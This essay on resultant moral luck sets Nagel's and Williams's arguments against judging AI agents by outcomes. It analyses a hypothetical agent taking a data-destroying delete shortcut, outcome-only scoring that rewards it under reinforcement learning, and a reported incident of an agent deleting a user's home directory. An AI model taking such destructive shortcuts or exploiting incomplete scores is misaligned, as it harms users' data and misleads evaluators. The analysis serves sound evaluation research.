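# Resultant moral luck and judging AI decisions by their actual outcomes

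## The difference between a good decision and a good result

Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out after someone has made a choice. A woman prepares well and applies for a job she wants, and her application was worth making even if the firm hires somebody else. A man who has not had his brakes checked for years is careless to drive across town, even if he arrives safely. Philosophers study such cases because people blame and praise one another partly for results. Psychologists and decision analysts study them because people also judge decisions by results. AI researchers have a newer reason to study them, because they test and train AI systems largely on outcomes, many of which depend partly on chance.

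The idea of resultant luck comes from a debate in moral philosophy that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel began in the 1970s. Nagel distinguished luck in results from luck in a person's circumstances, in her character and in the causes of her actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) illustrates luck in results with two pairs of drivers. In the first pair, both drivers take every precaution and obey every rule, but a dog runs in front of one car and dies. In the second, both drivers have forgotten to get their brakes checked and both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Within each pair, the drivers did the same thing for the same reasons with the same information, so the difference in outcome is resultant luck.

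Decision quality is how good a choice was, given what the decider knew or should have known at the time. Outcome quality is how good the result was. The two careful drivers made equally good decisions and the two negligent drivers made equally bad ones, but the outcomes differed within each pair.

Whether a decision was good depends mostly on what the decider knew or should have known at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, state the rule that decision analysts follow: information that becomes available only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. They quote Edwards, who wrote that "a decision is therefore a bet" and should be judged by the stakes and the odds. What the decider should have known includes facts they could have collected beforehand but did not bother to. Someone who deletes a folder without looking inside cannot plead ignorance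 of its contents, but someone who checks it properly first can, if they lose a file that no reasonable check would have found.

Results still matter. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* says that consistently better decisions lead to consistently better outcomes, though no single good decision guarantees a good outcome. In *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column in the American Statistical Association's magazine Amstat News, the statistician Mark Otto named each combination of good or bad decision and good or bad outcome. The drivers fit into his scheme as follows.

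| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved win: a careful driver gets home | Bad beat: a dog runs in front of a careful driver |
| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck: neglected brakes fail on an empty road | Just deserts: neglected brakes fail with a child ahead |

Otto considers dumb luck the most dangerous of the four, because it teaches people to repeat bad decisions. After a bad beat, he advises leaving the process alone. The label "just deserts" fits poker better than driving. The child did nothing to deserve being hit, and philosophers dispute whether the driver who hit the child deserves worse than the driver on the empty road.

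It can also be hard to tell which row a decision belongs in. Otto gives an example from the regulation of duck hunting. In a dry year with low duck counts, the model that advised the regulators recommended another generous hunting season, partly because a heavy harvest in a poor year would be informative. To keep everyone committed to the system, the technical team accepted the recommendation. The regulatory teams then all chose to take less than the full season. Otto does not settle whether the technical team made a good decision or a bad one that turned out well, and he suggests auditing good results as carefully as bad ones.

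### How agents come to have scores

An AI agent is a language model that works through software tools. It is usually scored by a result, such as whether the tests pass, the database shows the task completed, or the user approves. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, scored at the end.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls a rollout a "trial" and defines the outcome as the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, passes a repair only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already passed. Training can use such signals too. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025), the company trained its coding model GPT‑5‑Codex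 by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, partly so that the model would keep running tests until they passed.

Anthropic's guide also recommends grading the transcript, the full record of what the agent did, but engineers often look mainly at results. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*, criticize evaluations for tending to reduce an agent's behaviour to final task success. They propose a separate grade for whether the agent was right to act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover at a given point. Such grading takes a lot of work because it requires a key that records the right option for each decision. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess language models' decisions, describes such keys as often impractical to assemble. The researchers could not produce a credible one for their own experiment,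 and they rejected using outcomes as the key because that would measure the wrong thing.

Rollouts of the same task also differ because the model's output varies. An agent that checks every file in one rollout and skips the checks in the next has made two decisions, one better than the other, so this difference is not resultant luck. Resultant luck comes only from what happens after the choice and is outside the agent's control.

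### A cleanup with a shortcut

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an agent must delete the stale copies from a data store before a deadline and keep everything still in use. It can take a careful route, checking each item before removing it, which finishes in time with probability 0.90 and never destroys needed data. Or it can take a shortcut, one broad delete command, which finishes in time with probability 0.98 and destroys needed data with probability 0.02. Finishing scores 1, failing to finish scores 0, and destroying needed data scores −100. The agent knows these odds or could have worked them out.

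The expected score of a route is the sum of its possible scores, each multiplied by its probability. It is the average that a very long series of runs would approach.

| Route | Finishes (score 1) | Does not finish (score 0) | Destroys data (score −100) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Shortcut | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | −1.02 |

The careful route has an expected value of 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90. The shortcut has an expected value of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−100) = 0.98 − 2.00 = −1.02. The careful route is therefore the good decision and the shortcut the bad one, whatever the actual result.

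The careful route would still be the better choice if the penalty for destroying data were much smaller than 100 points. If the penalty were L points, the shortcut's expected score would be 0.98 − 0.02 × L, which equals the careful route's 0.90 when L is 4. So the careful route is better whenever destroying data is more than four times as bad as finishing the job is good. With the penalty fixed at 100, the shortcut would be worth taking only if it destroyed data less than about once in a thousand runs.

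Single runs give a different impression. Out of 100 shortcut runs, an average of 98 finish and score 1. Each of those 98 scores higher than a careful run that missed the deadline and scored 0, and the same as a careful run that finished. A manager who sees one shortcut run that worked and one careful run that came in late has seen a lucky result and an unlucky one, and she would rank the two decisions in the wrong order if she went by their scores.

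Something like the shortcut in the example also occurs in practice. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, OpenAI warns that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can hide commands that lead to data loss. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* concerns the investor Matt Shumer, who reported that an agent running on OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup task. One of the agent's helper processes had reportedly filled in a directory path wrongly and then run a delete command on the result. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged a handful of such deletions, all with the model in full-access mode and without a sandbox (an isolated space that limits what an agent can touch), and called them extremely rare and an honest mistake by the model.

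A handful of cases can't establish a rate, so these give no support to the example's 0.02, but they do have the same structure as the example. Other people presumably ran the same model in the same mode, without a sandbox, and lost nothing. If so, they accepted the same risk as the people who lost their files. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that cause data loss. OpenAI did that testing itself, and even a lower probability leaves some risk of disaster.

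### A score that leaves the harm out

Now suppose that destroying data scores 0, the same as missing the deadline. The shortcut's expected score becomes 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98, higher than the careful route's 0.90. If the only check is whether the stale copies are gone, an emptied data store also passes, and the shortcut's expected score rises to 1.00.

An incomplete score measures the wrong quantity, so more runs don't correct it the way they correct for bad luck. If the harm is scored at −100, a small sample may well make the shortcut look better by chance, but a large enough sample will correct the mistake, because the average settles near −1.02. If the harm is scored at 0, the average of a large sample settles near 0.98, and ten thousand runs would only make an evaluator more certain of the wrong answer.

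Graders can go wrong in this way even when nobody has forgotten a harm. Anthropic describes tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench in which an agent had to write a script but wasn't told where to save it, although the tests required a particular location. An agent could fail such a task through no fault of its own, and would fail every repeat unless it happened to pick that location. In another case, the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the user a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the evaluation as written counted this as a failure.

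An incomplete score can be fixed by adding what it leaves out. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex after noticing that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. According to the same system card, a simulated user made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and the model received a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two measures, one for avoiding overwrites alone and a combined one for completing a difficult task without overwriting data that should have been kept.

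The two measures rank the cleanup routes differently. On avoidance alone, the careful route gets 1.00 and the shortcut 0.98. That is the right order, but an agent that did nothing would also get 1.00. On the combined measure, if it is a plain pass or fail, the careful route gets 0.90 and the shortcut 0.98, because a late finish and a destroyed data store each count as one failure. The score also has to reflect how much worse the harm is than an ordinary failure, which a pass mark cannot do. Publishing both measures at least lets readers weigh the harm against the ordinary failures themselves.

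Luck matters again once the harm is scored properly, at −100. The shortcut is then a bad decision only because of 2 runs out of 100, and anyone who happens to see only some of the other 98 sees a perfect record.

If two firms let their AI agents take the same shortcut and only one loses its customers' records, should that firm get more blame, even though both made the same choice? If so, this is a case of moral luck, in which someone is correctly judged for something that depends largely on factors beyond their control.

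Baron and Hershey allow that results are sometimes good evidence about decisions. A person who knows nothing about a deck of cards learns something about its proportion of red cards by drawing from it, while a person who knows the deck is ordinary, and puts each card back, learns nothing. They also allow that a result can be a clue to what the decider knew. In the cleanup, suppose an observer knows the odds, cannot see which route the agent took, and thinks the two equally likely. A finished job raises the probability of the shortcut only from 50 to about 52 percent. A job that ends late with all its data intact is a failure, but it is the only result that proves the agent made the good decision to take the careful route, since the shortcut never ends that way.

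A system whose training rewards results can learn to take the shortcut. Some careful rollouts will end late and score 0, most rollouts of the shortcut will score 1, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever behavior scores better.

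## Nagel's and Williams's arguments that results affect moral judgment

Does the firm that lost its customers' records deserve more blame than the firm that took the same risk and lost nothing? Williams and Nagel raised an earlier form of this question at a symposium in 1976. Williams coined the phrase "moral luck" for his paper, and Nagel replied under the same title. Each later revised his paper for a book, Nagel in 1979 and Williams in 1981. Their arguments differ. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, holds that the debate since then has mostly followed Nagel and that Williams's argument has never fitted comfortably into it.

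Nagel and Williams both argued against a view they found in Immanuel Kant. Kant held that a good will is good because of its willing alone, and would be just as good if bad fortune kept it from achieving anything. Nagel supposes Kant would have said the same of a bad will, so an action that deserves condemnation when it ends badly deserves it just as much when luck makes it end well. On this view nobody can take a moral risk, because nothing that happens after a choice makes the chooser morally better or worse.

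### The Control Principle and the cases against it

Nagel begins with an idea he thinks people accept intuitively, that it is wrong to judge someone morally for what she could not control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Control Principle, which says that we may judge someone morally only to the extent that what we judge her for depends on factors under her control. So if two people differ only in things neither of them controlled, we should not judge one morally worse than the other.

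Ordinary excuses support the Control Principle. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her. Nagel lists physical force, involuntary movement and ignorance of the circumstances as excuses that work this way. He also separates blaming a person from thinking an event bad. Someone who accepts the principle can agree that a child's death is terrible whoever caused it, because the principle limits only what people may hold against the driver.

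Many moral judgments do not fit the principle that people can be judged only for what they control. Suppose two gunmen fire at their victims with the same intention. One victim dies, and the other lives because he was wearing a bulletproof vest or because a bird flew into the path of the bullet. People blame the murderer more than the failed murderer, and the law usually punishes him more, though neither man controlled the vest or the bird. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, prescribes the same punishment for at least some attempts as for the completed crimes.

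The example of the drivers with neglected brakes comes from Nagel. A truck driver who runs over a child entirely without fault will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. If his failure to check his brakes contributed to the death, he will blame himself for it, but if no child had been in the road, he would have had to blame himself only slightly for the same negligence. Nagel counts the difference between the two negligent drivers as moral luck, but not the faultless driver's case.

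Nagel thinks luck can enlarge a fault that is already there but cannot create one. Summaries sometimes blur this. In the textbook chapter *Responsibility and Moral Luck*, for example, McCracken and Stanley illustrate his idea with two equally careful drivers, one of whom hits a pedestrian, and write that people tend to blame that driver more.

Nagel suggests a rough rule for cases of negligence and attempt, in which overall culpability seems to correspond to the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. With invented numbers, a fault of 0 gives a culpability of 0 however terrible the result, which is the right answer for the careful driver. A fault of 2 gives 100 if the harm is 50, but only 2 if the harm is 1. The rule can't be exact, because a harm of 0 would make culpability 0 whatever the fault, and Nagel thinks negligence deserves some blame even when nothing happens. By this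 rule, the firm that lost its customers' records is more to blame than its lucky rival, though only if it was at fault in allowing the shortcut.

Nagel argues that people who blame the unlucky driver more are not simply upset by the death, because they can work out the verdict before they know the result. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while rushing up the stairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not. This shows that the judgment isn't a passing reaction to bad news, but not that it is correct, since people can also predict their own unfair reactions.

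In some cases the result affects more than the amount of blame. In 1825 the Decembrists, a group of Russian rebels, persuaded troops under their command to revolt against the tsar. Nagel says that they would be heroes if they had overthrown him and set up a constitutional government. Instead they failed, and bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. Nagel thinks a decision like theirs can be open to reproach if it turns out badly, even if it was made well on the available information. He accepts that we can assess such a decision by what its makers could have known, but he thinks another assessment must wait for the outcome, because the outcome determines what they have done. He adds that some acts are so bad in themselves, or so risky, that no result can make them right.

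### How the principle leaves nothing to judge

A defender of the Control Principle can say that people should ignore results and judge only the choice. Adam Smith recommended this but admitted that hardly anyone does it in particular cases. Nagel agrees that it sounds rational, but objects that anyone who sets aside luck in results has the same reason to set aside the other three kinds of luck he distinguishes.

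1. Resultant luck is the kind that separates the two gunmen. Without it, the murderer and the failed murderer are equally to blame, and each still has to answer for his intention.
2. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. Ordinary Germans under the Nazis faced a test of courage that most of them failed. People in other countries might have failed it too, but they never had to take it. Someone who became a concentration camp officer might have led a quiet life if he had moved to Argentina. Subtracting this luck means that people can no longer be blamed for what they actually intended, only for what they would have intended in one situation or another.
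3. Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is, including one's inclinations, capacities and temperament. What someone would do in a given situation depends partly on these. Nagel's example is an envious person who congratulates his rivals warmly and never harms them. People condemn him for the envy anyway, although he cannot help feeling it. Kant would set temperament aside and judge only the will.
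4. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does. If earlier events also produced the act of will, then that was not under her control either. This is the old problem of free will. Some philosophers think the category redundant, because circumstantial and constitutive luck already cover everything in it.

After the fourth subtraction, Nagel writes, the area of genuine agency, and with it legitimate moral judgment, seems to shrink to an "extensionless point", a point with no size. Limiting agency to what happens in the mind does not help. He cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg's observation that a coughing fit can interrupt a decision as easily as something can deflect a bullet.

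The argument threatens praise and blame, but Nagel says it leaves other kinds of evaluation intact. Judgments of decision quality should be among these, because an observer can rank the careful route above the shortcut by comparing the odds, without settling whether the chooser had any control over his own character. The decision analyst's rule of ignoring information that arrived later concerns what the chooser could have known, so it can stand even if the Control Principle fails.

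Nagel gives a reason not to drop the Control Principle, even though it leads to such an unacceptable conclusion. Each time people notice a new way in which someone lacked control, they feel that this matters in the new case too, so the principle is not just a generalization from a few easy cases. He compares it with scepticism about knowledge, where the ordinary ways of challenging a belief seem to rule out all knowledge when applied consistently.

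Nagel also considers the blunter reply that the murderer did commit a murder and is responsible for what he actually did, however much luck helped him do it. His only objection is that this doesn't explain why anyone felt a need to discount the luck in the first place. The objection is fairly weak, because a defender of the reply could say that people learn to excuse others in cases of force and ignorance and then extend the habit too far. Whether the reply succeeds depends largely on whether the feeling that luck should be discounted is an insight or a mistake, and later critics of the paper disagree about that.

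Nagel believes that in a sense the problem has no solution. People see themselves from the inside, with a rough boundary between what they do and what happens to them, and feel guilt and pride about what they do. They extend this view to other people when they blame them. They can also look from the outside, where a person is a thing among other things and her actions are events with causes she did not make. People can deplore or celebrate an event but not blame it. Every discovery about luck pushes people towards this outside view, which they cannot live with because it leaves them "with no one to be". Denying that earlier causes determine our actions would not help, he thinks, because an uncaused action would still be something that happens. Nagel does not claim to have proved that the two views are incompatible. He says he has no account of the inside view, and that a solution would need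 one.

### Gauguin and justification by success

Williams says very little about morality until the end of his paper. He first asks whether luck can decide if a person was justified, even in his own eyes, in what he did. His main example is a painter he calls Gauguin, loosely based on the historical one. This Gauguin leaves his family, who have a real claim on him, for a life in which he can paint. He cares about them and knows how his leaving will hurt them, but he can't know whether he will become the painter he hopes to be. Williams claims that only success can justify the choice. Gauguin has a basis for thinking he was justified if he succeeds, and none if he fails.

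Williams then asks whether a moral rule could have justified Gauguin at the time. A rule that great artists may neglect their families would not have helped Gauguin, who could not yet know whether he was one. A rule for people who are convinced that they are great artists would justify people who delude themselves. Williams thinks a rule for people who are reasonably convinced is if anything worse, because nobody can say what would make the conviction reasonable. He asks whether Gauguin should consult professors of art. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the good they produce, can say that it was better that Gauguin went, but Williams thinks this amounts to saying that it was better that it happened, which doesn't tell us whether Gauguin was justified.

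It also matters how Gauguin fails. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from ever painting again, he made the choice for nothing, but he has not found out that he was wrong. Williams calls this extrinsic luck, because the cause lies outside the project. If Gauguin arrives, paints for years and turns out to lack the gift, his bad luck is intrinsic to the project. Williams writes that what would prove him wrong is not just "that it [the project] failed, but that he failed". Both kinds of failure leave Gauguin without a justification, but only intrinsic failure makes him unjustified.

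Intrinsic luck can also depend partly on someone else. In Tolstoy's novel, Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for her lover Vronsky, but she needs more from the relationship than it can give. If Vronsky had died in an accident, Anna would have lost what she hoped for, but his death would not have shown that her hopes were mistaken. If he had killed himself, Williams thinks, her project itself would have failed.

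Gauguin's luck in having talent differs somewhat from the luck of the two negligent drivers. The child runs into the road after the driver has neglected his brakes, and an injury on the voyage would likewise happen after Gauguin has chosen. His talent, though, may have been largely settled when he left, but he had no way of finding out. Williams counts it as luck relative to what Gauguin could take into account. So an accident after the choice can deprive Gauguin of his justification, but only a discovery about himself can prove him wrong. Anna's case is mixed, since her relationship went wrong over time.

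Williams thinks most decisions are unlike Gauguin's. Someone who deliberates well but is unlucky can be sorry about the result, still stand by how she decided, and see nothing to change next time. Someone who deliberates badly but gets a good result can be glad of it and still resolve to think harder. Williams says that looking back this way makes sense only for a person who faces a series of similar decisions. He also describes a trustee who gambles with money that belongs to children. The trustee has no right to do this, even if the children would get all the winnings, and winning does not remove the objection. A firm that lets an agent take the shortcut with its customers' records is much more like the trustee than like Gauguin, because the records are not the firm's to risk and it will face the same choice again.

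Gauguin's choice is different because it changes the person who will look back on it. If he succeeds, his later life will get much of its meaning from the painting, so he can't fundamentally regret the decision that made that life possible. If he fails, he will look back from a life in which the project has proved worthless. Williams uses this against John Rawls, the American political philosopher, who advised a rational person to act so that he need never blame himself however things turn out. Gauguin can't follow that advice because he can't know in advance what standards his later self will judge him by.

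### The lorry driver and agent-regret

Williams's other well-known case is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Anyone can regret anything, in the sense of thinking that it would have been much better if things had gone otherwise. Williams calls the regret a person can feel only about his own past actions "agent-regret", and it can include regret for harm he caused unintentionally and without fault.

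People who feel agent-regret often want to make amends, and Williams offers a test based on this. Suppose an insurance company compensates the victim and someone else has paid the premiums. If that would settle the agent's unease, he was regretting the harm much as a spectator would. The lorry driver would presumably still be uneasy. Other people will try to comfort him by telling him it wasn't his fault, and Williams thinks they are right to, but they would also have some doubt about a driver who accepted this too readily. Williams allows that people can punish themselves irrationally over such things, but he thinks it would be a kind of insanity never to feel agent-regret at all.

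Williams uses the driver's case to argue against the idea that people can limit their sense of what they have done to what they intended. A person's history as an agent includes much that she never willed, and Williams argues that if she cares about what she has done in the world, she has to accept some of it as hers merely because it happened. The driver's feeling is not evidence that he deserves blame, and Williams does not treat it as evidence of that.

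What actually happened, beyond anything they willed, determines how both Gauguin and the lorry driver must think about their own actions. But the driver deeply wishes he had done something else, while Gauguin wishes this only if he fails. Lang asks why a successful Gauguin should not also feel agent-regret, given that he abandoned his family on purpose and the driver was blameless. Williams has some room for this, since he says that a person can regret what he had to do without wishing, all things considered, that he had done otherwise.

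### What Williams concluded about morality

Williams thinks Kant's view of morality attracts people because it consoles them. People are unequal in birth, talent and fortune, but on Kant's view anyone can achieve moral worth. For this to be much comfort, moral worth has to be both immune to luck and the most important kind of worth. If it were one value among many, being able to count on it would matter much less.

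The Gauguin case challenges both requirements. If success gives him a moral justification, then moral justification depends on luck. If his justification is of some other kind, then morality is not supreme, because people who love the paintings have reason to be glad that he went. Williams accepts that even if Gauguin succeeds, his family may still justifiably complain. Williams's Gauguin also shares other people's moral concerns, so he takes his risk within morality, and the case is not a simple victory of art over morality. Williams concludes that people who accept such cases will still have a concept of morality, but it will be less important than their present one, and so not really the same concept.

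In a postscript published in the 1990s, Williams wrote that he had expected the phrase "moral luck" to suggest an oxymoron. He still thought it did, because part of the point of our conception of morality is to provide "a shelter against luck". He also thought his paper had misled some readers into supposing that he saw a difficulty in every possible way of regulating how people treat one another. To prevent this, he proposed using "ethics" for any such scheme that works through informal sanctions and acquired dispositions, and "morality" for the particular system that insists on resisting luck.

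### Where the two arguments part

Lang describes Nagel's concerns as roughly internal to morality and Williams's as being about its limits. Nagel asks how much blame a person deserves. His lucky drunk driver and failed murderer are still blameworthy, but less so than the driver and the murderer whose victims died. Williams asks whether a good result can give someone a justification he could not have had beforehand, and so protect him from some of the moral criticism he would otherwise face.

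Nagel and Williams also disagree about what a person can know when choosing. Nagel's parent on the stairs already knows which verdict goes with which result, and anyone else could work it out. Williams's Gauguin can foresee that success or failure will determine how he judges his choice, but he does not yet have the point of view from which he will judge it.

Nagel objects to Williams in a footnote. If Gauguin's success cannot justify him to others but still determines his deepest feelings about the decision, that shows only that his deepest feelings need not be moral. It does not show that morality is subject to luck. Nagel argues that if Gauguin's judgment after the event were moral, it would imply a conditional judgment beforehand, that leaving his family will be justified if he becomes a great painter and unforgivable if he does not.

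Williams replied in the 1981 version that a justification can be moral without silencing every complaint. People may approve of a politician's decision and still admit that he wronged somebody, who need not accept the justification. Williams was still willing to grant that Gauguin's justification may not be a moral one, and he doubted that much depended on the word "moral". He argued further in the postscript that if people shun and despise someone, and he despises himself, he gets no comfort from hearing that none of these reactions is a moral one.

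## Whether the unlucky agent is more to blame: the main replies

According to the most popular position in the debate over moral luck, the firm that lost its customers' records deserves no more blame than the firm that took the same shortcut and lost nothing. Its defenders accept that luck in a person's circumstances or character can change what she deserves, but deny that luck in results can. Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, reports the position's popularity but argues that it is unstable, comparing the possible positions through an example involving five people and a party.

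- Killer drives home drunk, swerves, hits the curb and kills a pedestrian.
- Merely Reckless drives and swerves in exactly the same way, but nobody is standing at the curb.
- No Start gets drunk and gets into her car, but the engine won't turn over, so she calls a cab.
- Works Tonight planned to go to the party and would have driven home drunk, but her employer calls her in to work.
- Scarred Childhood lost her father to a drunk driver and subconsciously formed a policy of never driving drunk. Without that trauma she would have driven home drunk too.

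Killer and Merely Reckless differ only in their results. Merely Reckless differs from No Start and Works Tonight in her circumstances, and from Scarred Childhood in her character. How much blame each deserves depends on which kinds of luck can affect it.

| Luck that can change how much blame someone deserves | Order, from most blame to least |
|---|---|
| None | All five equal |
| Circumstances and character, but not results | Killer and Merely Reckless equal, then No Start, then Works Tonight and Scarred Childhood |
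| Circumstances, character and results | Killer, then Merely Reckless, then No Start, then Works Tonight and Scarred Childhood |

### Judging only the choice

Adam Smith held that all praise and blame for an action must ultimately belong to the intention or feeling behind it. According to the economist David Friedman's *Moral Luck: Part II*, Smith thought people were wrong to let results sway their judgments but that it was good they did, and he took this as evidence of God's benevolence. Smith's rule fits the two gunmen better than the negligent drivers, who intended no harm, though he could perhaps count a lack of care for others as a feeling. The main objection, from Nagel, is that luck also affects people's intentions and feelings.

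Michael Zimmerman accepts that objection. He separates the scope of someone's responsibility (what she is responsible for) from its degree (how much praise or blame she deserves). Only Killer is responsible for a death, so the scope differs between Killer and Merely Reckless, but Zimmerman thinks the degree is the same because only luck separates them. He can therefore agree that the murderer committed a murder and the failed murderer didn't, and still deny that the murderer is more to blame.

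One could argue that the unlucky driver deserves more blame because both drivers are to blame for driving recklessly, and the unlucky one is also to blame for running over a child. Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, considers this argument and calls it a linguistic trick. The unlucky driver did do something the other did not, but only because of events outside the drivers' control. Anyone who counts this as a separate charge is assuming that such events can increase blame, which is the point in dispute.

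Zimmerman then applies the same reasoning to circumstances and character. Works Tonight did nothing wrong, so her responsibility has no scope, but he holds that she is as blameworthy as Merely Reckless because she would freely have driven drunk if she had gone to the party. In another of his examples, George kills Henry. Georg does not kill Henrik, but only because he is too timid, too thick-skinned to mind Henrik's insults, or too deaf to hear them. As Hanna (2014) describes the view in *Moral Luck Defended*, Georg is as culpable as people usually take murderers to be, although he has murdered nobody.

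Zimmerman's view implies that everyone deserves blame for countless things they never did and never thought of doing, which is hard to believe. Hanna imagines Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful, isolated utopia and never developed the traits she would need to resist tyranny. Jenny would collaborate if she lived under a regime like the Nazis', but Hanna thinks she is less culpable than an actual collaborator. Other critics doubt that there is any fact about what someone would freely have done in a situation she never faced. Zimmerman accepts that his view makes ordinary moral judgments radically incomplete. He also concedes that he may not be able to remove all luck in character, because someone without certain traits might no longer be the same person, so there would be no fact about what she would have done without them. Hartman thinks this concession undermines the whole view, because it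 explains why Zimmerman can't remove that last piece of luck but not why it is any fairer than the luck he does remove.

Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case against Moral Luck*, defend a more modest version. They too hold that results can change what someone is responsible for without changing how much blame she deserves. They also agree with Zimmerman about some people who would have done wrong but never had the chance. They admit that people seldom blame anyone for this and may hesitate even in idealized examples, but they attribute the hesitation to the difficulty of knowing what someone would have done. This explanation succeeds for real people but is weaker for Works Tonight, since Hartman stipulates that she would have driven. Enoch and Marmor would have to say that readers bring their everyday doubts to the example despite the stipulation.

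Enoch later offered an argument that doesn't rely on such hypothetical wrongdoers. A basketball coach must choose who takes the last shot of a tied game. An observer can assess how rational her choice was from the probabilities available to her, whether or not the ball goes in. So at least one familiar kind of evaluation ignores resultant luck, and Enoch sees no reason why moral evaluation could not do the same. He adds that people care about such evaluations because they want to predict behavior, and the quality of the coach's decision is a better guide to her next one than whether the shot went in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often do predict from past results, rationally or not, and that Mitchell Berman's account of what blame is for gives results a different role. Even without the point about prediction, the parallel gives anyone who thinks moral evaluation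 works differently some reason to explain why.

Matthew Talbert (2024) argues from a different kind of case. Two assassins shoot a man, and either bullet would have killed him. Two other assassins shoot a hardier man, who dies only because both bullets hit him. Some philosophers think that a person is more responsible for a death the more she contributed to causing it. But which pair contributed more depends on one's theory of causation. It may be the first pair on a theory that traces the transfer of energy, and the second on a theory based on what would have happened without each shot. Talbert finds it implausible that anyone needs such a theory to decide how much to blame the assassins, so he concludes that causal contribution does not affect the degree of blame. If results can affect blame only through the agent's causal contribution to them, they don't affect its degree either. A defender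 of moral luck could reply that it matters whether someone caused a death, not how much she contributed. Talbert's argument would then rule out grading blame by causal contribution, but not a difference in blame between Killer and Merely Reckless.

### When a bad result is evidence of a bad decision

People who deny that results change blame still have to explain why nearly everyone acts as if they did. Norvin Richards argues that the practice is partly reasonable because observers rarely know how careless someone was or how firmly she meant to do harm, and the result is a clue. Since observers have to act on what they know, the result can affect how they are entitled to treat her, but it does not affect what she deserves.

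Wolf describes several ways in which harm makes people blame more. They are more likely to hear about a bribed fire inspector if the building burns down. It is hard to tell how reckless a driver was, and if he has run over a child, people suspect he was very reckless. They are also angrier and sadder after a disaster, and blaming someone lets them express those feelings. Of these, only the suspicion about the driver treats the result as evidence about the decision.

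The strength of that evidence is the probability of this result after a bad decision divided by its probability after a good one. An observer multiplies their initial odds that the decision was bad by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the result is no evidence about the decision.

In the cleanup example, the careful route never destroys needed data, so destroyed data proves that the agent took the shortcut, but real precautions are seldom perfect. Suppose the careful route also destroys needed data once in a thousand runs, when it meets a file that no reasonable check would flag, while the shortcut destroys it once in fifty, as before. Destroyed data is then 20 times as probable after the shortcut. The careful route still finishes in time in only 90 percent of runs, against the shortcut's 98 percent, so a job finished in time is slightly more probable after the shortcut. How much either result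 should change the beliefs of an observer who cannot see the route depends on how common shortcuts were to begin with.

| Probability of the shortcut before the result | After destroyed data | After a job finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 52% |
| 10% | 69% | 11% |
| 1% | 17% | 1% |

If half of all agents take the shortcut, an observer who sees destroyed data can be fairly sure that this agent took it. If only one agent in a hundred does, the observer should think the agent was probably careful and unlucky, even though the result is 20 times as likely after a shortcut. In all three rows, a finished job is almost no evidence of whether the agent took the shortcut. Someone who follows the evidence will therefore often suspect the unlucky agent and hardly ever suspect the lucky one, without believing that luck changes what either deserves.

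Wolf imagines two truck drivers who both neglected their brakes, which raised their risk of an accident by ten percent. If that means 1.1 times the normal risk, an observer who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a driver had neglected his brakes should raise that to only about 52 percent after an accident. The severity of the harm does not affect this calculation, so a child's death is no better evidence of neglect than a dented bumper if neglect makes both more likely in the same proportion. Anyone who becomes far more certain after the death is responding to something other than the evidence.

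Now suppose the observer reads the full transcript, and it records the broad delete command and everything the agent knew or could have checked. The probability that the agent took the shortcut is 100 percent before the observer learns the result. It is still 100 percent if the data is gone, and still 100 percent if the job finished perfectly. If R is a complete record of the decision,

P(bad decision | R and the result) = P(bad decision | R).

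A good result cannot make taking the shortcut a better decision, so once the process is fully known, the result is no longer evidence of how good the decision was.

This holds only if the record is complete. A transcript may show exactly which command the agent ran and still leave the observer unsure how dangerous it was. Suppose the observer thinks the command is equally likely to destroy needed data once in 2,000 runs, which would make the shortcut worth taking, or once in 50. After one loss, the probability of the higher risk rises to about 98 percent. The observer has learned a lot about the command, but has learned something about the decision only if the agent could have found out the risk beforehand. If it couldn't, the loss doesn't count against this agent, though it would count against the next one that runs the command knowing what happened.

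In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, Lewis raises a different worry about using results as evidence. He considers the proposal that the law punishes successful attempts more because they are more likely to have been wholehearted. He grants that success is some evidence of this and that wholehearted attempts deserve more punishment. But a wholehearted attempt may fail and a halfhearted one may succeed, and a court usually has other evidence. He imagines that older criminals are on average more wholehearted than young ones, and that age is a slightly better guide than success. Nobody would think it just to set sentences by age, and he argues that it is no more just to treat success, another unreliable piece of evidence, as conclusive.

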